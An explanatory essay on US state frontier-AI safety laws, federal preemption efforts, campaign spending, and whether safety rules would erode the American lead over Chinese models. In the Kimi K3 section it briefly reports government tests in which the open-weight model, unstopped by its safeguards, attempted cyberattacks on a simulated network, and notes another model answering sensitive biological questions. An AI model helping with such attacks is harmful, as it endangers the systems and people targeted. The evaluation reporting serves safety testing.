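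In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores replied to the general claim that regulation kills innovation. New York has made financial companies meet cybersecurity standards since 2017, he wrote, and since 2019 it has required data security from any business that handles New Yorkers' information. He argued that this experience disproves the prediction that such laws drive companies away. It is decent evidence that companies put up with such rules, but weaker evidence about competition with China, because New York banks were not competing with Chinese rivals for a lead measured in months.

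### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had declined to do so by legislation. In Executive Order 14365 he wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that excessive state regulation stood in the way. He also objected that a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* recounts. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it found onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

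The stated reasons for Trump's order include the idea of a race, which no one can show for the veto of SB 1047. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. By June 2026 states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order created some legal uncertainty, and in August KPMG (2026) still listed possible federal challenges to the state laws as an open question. The order may also have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, though that would be hard to detect.

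Hochul signed an amended act without the ban on risky releases. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the final version "harmonizes directly with existing rules", which were mainly California's. Copying California's rules addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws better than it addresses the China argument, because it spares American developers a second set of rules but puts no burden on Chinese developers.

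### The Bores race

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember. Leading the Future had got the result it wanted, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, so its attacks may have made him better known. The China argument probably didn't sway voters, since both candidates supported the law that was supposed to help China, and the super PAC's early advertisements attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities.

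The industry's side spent more at first, but later reporting put a rival group's spending higher. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported $1.1 million in spending against Bores and $450,000 for him. Later in the campaign, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported that Leading the Future had spent over $7 million against him and that Public First Action, a rival group that Anthropic helps fund, had spent $10 million.

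Published totals for Leading the Future differ partly because they come from different dates and partly because they cover different organisations. The name refers to both a single super PAC and a network of committees and nonprofits. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network had raised more than $140 million since its launch, while the super PAC alone had raised $25 million that quarter. The $100 million at the launch was money that donors had committed and the group had not yet spent.

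The groups' records in other races don't reveal much about the argument either. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates at the time of a CNBC count, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Both sides won nearly everywhere, probably because they chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

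In the elections of 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Those campaigns were mostly about utility bills, water and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about safety laws. Polls provide more direct evidence. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is close to the choice in the China argument, but the question did not mention China, and some people might answer differently if it did. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

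### What the enacted laws require

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when it enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and they focus on the most severe harms. They apply to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with large revenues face the heaviest duties. A large developer must publish a plan that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides when to use them. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

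The main differences, as the Future of Privacy Forum, Brookings and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describe them, are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
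| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to anonymous reporters |

None of the three requires a developer to get a licence or official approval before releasing a model. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, reviewed the laws in October. In the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

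These laws are much lighter than SB 1047, though the China argument may not be why. Wiener turned to transparency after the veto, which is consistent with the argument having had an effect. But the fight over SB 1047 also involved costs to start-ups, open-source models and Newsom's doubts about size thresholds, and any of these could have led to the lighter laws.

State AI laws now reach well beyond frontier safety. Connecticut's SB 5, among other things, requires employers who announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI, a rule that has little effect on the race to build the best model. The governor signed the bill despite an industry request for a veto.

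### Does the patchwork complaint stand without China?

Even if China had no AI companies, an American developer that had to follow fifty different definitions of the same incident would waste money on lawyers without making anyone safer. This is a real cost of leaving AI regulation to the states, and it's a better argument for the industry than competition with China.

While the RAISE Act was still a bill that would have required yearly outside audits, Lawfare published a strong version of the argument that state laws could conflict. If a few states copied the bill, developers might need different auditors in different states, each applying different standards. Passing the hardest audit would not always satisfy the other states, whereas a company can comply with different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

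The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made the complaint again in December 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly every state with an active legislative session had introduced AI bills that year. The group warned that varying definitions and enforcement standards raise costs and create legal uncertainty. In its statement, it referred to America's ability to lead in AI but did not mention China.

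The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of the problem. Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, a newsletter piece that takes preemption seriously, grants that the vast majority of the "1,000 state AI bills" are not worth worrying about, and that some merely tell an agency to write a report. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had complained of 50 states going in 50 directions, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026) examined the state AI laws of 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus. States that share concerns can still impose different compliance requirements, but the requirements for frontier models are similar. OpenAI has endorsed the common framework of the three state frontier-model laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A year earlier, it had warned that inconsistent state rules would benefit Chinese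 companies.

So the complaint is weak for frontier safety laws now, but stronger for laws on chatbots, watermarks and liability, which differ more between states. It would also grow stronger for frontier laws if other states required audits like Illinois's but set their own tests.

Andreessen Horowitz also makes a constitutional argument against state AI laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from excessively burdening interstate trade. Courts would have to weigh those burdens against local benefits, and states sometimes win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's animal welfare standards for pork sold in the state, although farmers elsewhere raise most of the pigs.

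Even if a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem, that is an argument only for uniform rules, and a strict federal law would provide those as well as a weak one.

### Congress narrows its offer

By 2026 the sponsors of preemption in Congress were offering federal regulation in exchange. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, and states could still regulate how people sell and use AI. Large developers would face federal duties much like those in the three state laws, plus audits every six months by licensed outside organisations. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the line between development and use would be hard to draw, for instance when a chatbot law requires a company to change how it trains its model.

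In November, Trahan's FRONTIER Act switched to floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. The revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It has not become law. Floor preemption would deny the industry much of what it had wanted from Congress, because states could keep adding their own rules.

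*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Newsom proposed new rules for California that would set baseline safety standards for developers, require outside oversight, cap AI that improves itself and give the state emergency power to shut AI systems down. He had vetoed a less demanding bill two years earlier.

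## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead over China?

Whether a delay would lose the United States its lead depends on how far ahead it is. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

### How far behind are Chinese models?

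Sacks's figure fitted the evidence at the time. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government measures the gap too, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a version of item response theory, a method from school testing that judges students and exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

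p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had about 14 times its odds of solving a given task.

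The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as American models only two months old. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. Private tests are probably the better guide because developers can train their models towards public ones. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results. The next leading Chinese model did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December.

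Some much smaller figures for the gap are percentage differences in test scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A small difference in scores can hide a long delay, because all good models get nearly full marks on an easy test. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

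### What Kimi K3 changed

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see.

K3 did much worse on other tests. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. British and American government testers also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

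People disagreed about how far China trailed the United States overall. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the gap, once six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months, and at least four. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used early results to estimate Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index and placed it between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old.

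The estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months looks right for July. American companies have released stronger models since then, and in late November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

K3 also gave the industry a good argument that doesn't depend on who is ahead. Moonshot has released the model's weights, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. A rule that keeps an American model from helping hackers does less good once they can download a Chinese model that will. But this argument applies only to what K3 can do. On 41 tasks that involved breaking into a browser's software, K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which was the most serious result. The best American models did so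 on an average of 20 tasks, so rules for those models still cover dangerous abilities that hackers can't get from K3.

Industry leaders drew opposite lessons. Within two weeks, Huang was gathering signatures for open models and Amodei was calling for mandatory safety testing, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes.

### Models that the public cannot use

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic's staff could use the Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got access in April. K3 was far behind Mythos Preview by scaling01's estimates.

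Including such a model means measuring the lead by how long China will need to match the best American model, rather than by the age of the American model that K3 can match. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and predicted that they would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Extending the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies gave nearly nine months. These forecasts have wide margins of error, and Chinese companies may be holding back models too. Still, the American lead is probably longer for internal models than for public ones, and the internal lead matters more if AI helps to build its successors.

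### What do safety rules cost?

The reporting duties in the state laws need not delay a model's release, but there are few good estimates of what compliance costs frontier developers. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance for a high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation was far more pessimistic that year, estimating a total cost to the European economy of €31 billion over five years. Both estimates concern products such as hiring software, so they are of little use for judging the costs for frontier models.

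Testing mainly delays release. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work that no law required. No Chinese developer overtook OpenAI, but Chinese developers were further behind then, and a six-month delay would matter more today. The effect of liability is the hardest to predict. It could make a developer hold a risky model for longer or keep its weights private, but nobody can calculate the delay in advance because it depends on accidents that have not happened and on what courts decide.

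The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, and few of the 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 deal with frontier safety. Even if Wagener is right, his figure measures a gain to the federal budget, not a delay in US AI development that could be compared with China's lag.

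Europe was already well behind in AI when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the timing doesn't support Andreessen's claim that the Act killed AI development there. Investors may have stayed away because they saw the law coming, but Europe also had less venture capital and privacy rules that predate the Act, and no one has separated the effects of these causes. American developers offer a cleaner comparison, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the European code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, including its safety chapter, and kept their lead.

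### What would a 30-day test do?

Suppose a law made American developers hold every finished frontier model for 30 days while the government tested it. If the best public Chinese model is five months behind, the law would cut the gap to four months. The gap would shrink only once, because developers would keep training the next model during the test. That model would also come out 30 days late, rather than 60.

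A law that stopped research for 30 days before each new model would reduce the lead much more. A developer with three new models a year would lose 90 days every year, and if China kept up its pace, a six-month lead would disappear in two years.

Delaying a release by a month still loses the company sales of a product that may be out of date within the year, and customers wait a month longer, which matters if adoption decides the contest. There has been one short trial of this. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Moonshot released K3 the next month, but it must have started work on the model long before.

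Even a delay to training may set back AI progress by less than the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week wait before its next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the wait. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime and can improve the later run, and its competitors are not waiting. A law that stopped training at every American developer would presumably cause a longer setback. The estimate also weakens the case for such delays, because dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, so most of any safety benefit would have to come from work done during the six weeks.

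### China's own rules

The China argument also depends on Chinese developers being free of similar burdens. China's rules are stricter than the American state laws in one respect, because many developers there need government approval before they launch a product.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse 95%, and another 500 to test whether it refuses too often. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated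 text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

Much of this is censorship. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, are familiar concerns in the West. The standard barely covers models that help people build weapons or that escape human control. A government framework updated in September 2025 covers those dangers, but it is voluntary.

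China's regulator enforces its content rules. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and in a campaign the following spring it acted against more than 3,500 AI products. Enforcement is weaker for tests of severe dangers. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, evaluated 15 Chinese models and rated nine medium risk, but most of the test results it has reported are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did.

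The Interim Measures also exempt research and any service that is not offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model without seeking approval. The premise that China does not restrict its own developers is thus wrong about product launches but mostly right about frontier research, where an American pause would damage the lead most. An American law that only delayed releases would impose a requirement that China already imposes on its own companies.

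### Would China slow down too?

American advances reach Chinese developers through published papers, open-weight models released by companies such as Meta, and theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

The most disputed route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers or grades. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that federal agencies have since accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies' own gains in efficiency. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown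 and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is widely accepted in the industry, which is true, but the American complaint is about copying without permission.

American rules could slow both countries if Chinese progress depends on American progress. A September 2026 analysis, summarised by ChinaTechNews in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), compares the two countries to a speedboat and the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does. The analysis quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese companies rely on distillation because they have only about a tenth of American computing power.

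The comparison does not hold over short periods. A skier cannot overtake the boat, but a developer five months behind still has five months of American work to learn from after the Americans stop. China would keep catching up at first and slow down only as it ran out of things to copy. Even then, it could still make progress on its own. Lambert describes K3 as the work of a company that is good at scaling up known methods, which it could keep doing without American help. A long American pause would therefore probably erase most of the lead before it slowed China much.

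Fedasiuk holds that China has caught up, and also describes it as freeriding in the title of Fedasiuk (2026), *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. The more China freerides, the less a Chinese model's score indicates how fast China could advance by itself.

Some safety rules would protect the lead. Security standards make models harder to steal, and checks on who is using a model make it harder to distill. A 30-day wait before release also delays Chinese developers from querying the new model.

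### How much do export controls matter?

Chinese executives say chips hold them back. In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, gave China only a slim chance of catching up and blamed American export controls, among other things, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. In testimony to Congress that April, Kyle Chan of Brookings also cited a shortage of capital as a constraint, which no chip policy would fix.

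K3 is evidence for both sides. Moonshot built it despite the controls, but then had to suspend new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. This suggests the controls limit how many people can use a Chinese model more than they limit its quality. Huang's objection, that the controls push China to make its own chips, is about the longer term, and there is not yet enough evidence to judge it.

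Nobody has measured what the gap would be without export controls. But a shortage of computing power affects every experiment, training run and customer, year after year, whereas a release test causes a single 30-day delay. A government that worried mainly about the lead would gain more from chip policy than from repealing reporting duties.

### Is there one race with one winner?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint towards superintelligence, the premise that makes the American lead seem so important. He also argues that American talk of a race could create one while weakening safety and cooperation. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body critical of Beijing, partly supports his view. It finds that American companies have bet on frontier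 models that need enormous computing power, while China has organised around open models and rapid use across its economy, so each country could lead in the contest it cares about most.

Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the belief that scrapping oversight brings security through dominance, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that the dangers of AI call for stronger rules. Some conservatives agree in part. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China will win if no one uses American technology, and that lighter oversight would not be the cause.

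People who think the lead is decisive can grant that China isn't sprinting today. It could start at any time, and K3 shows that it has capable developers. The main argument for a decisive lead is about how fast AI improves. scaling01 writes that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months, and that whoever controls superhuman programmers will have a gigantic strategic advantage. At that rate, a six-month lead means handling tasks nearly three times as long, and a 30-day lead means handling tasks about 19% longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

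The measured lead is shorter than that, so it would be decisive only if AI began to improve itself so fast that a few months brought years of progress. There has been little sign of this since 2023, as Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones. But scaling01 also found that Anthropic's models, counting Mythos Preview, were improving by 25 index points a year, compared with about 14 for Moonshot's. If that difference lasts, the gap will widen even if every American release has to undergo a 30-day test.
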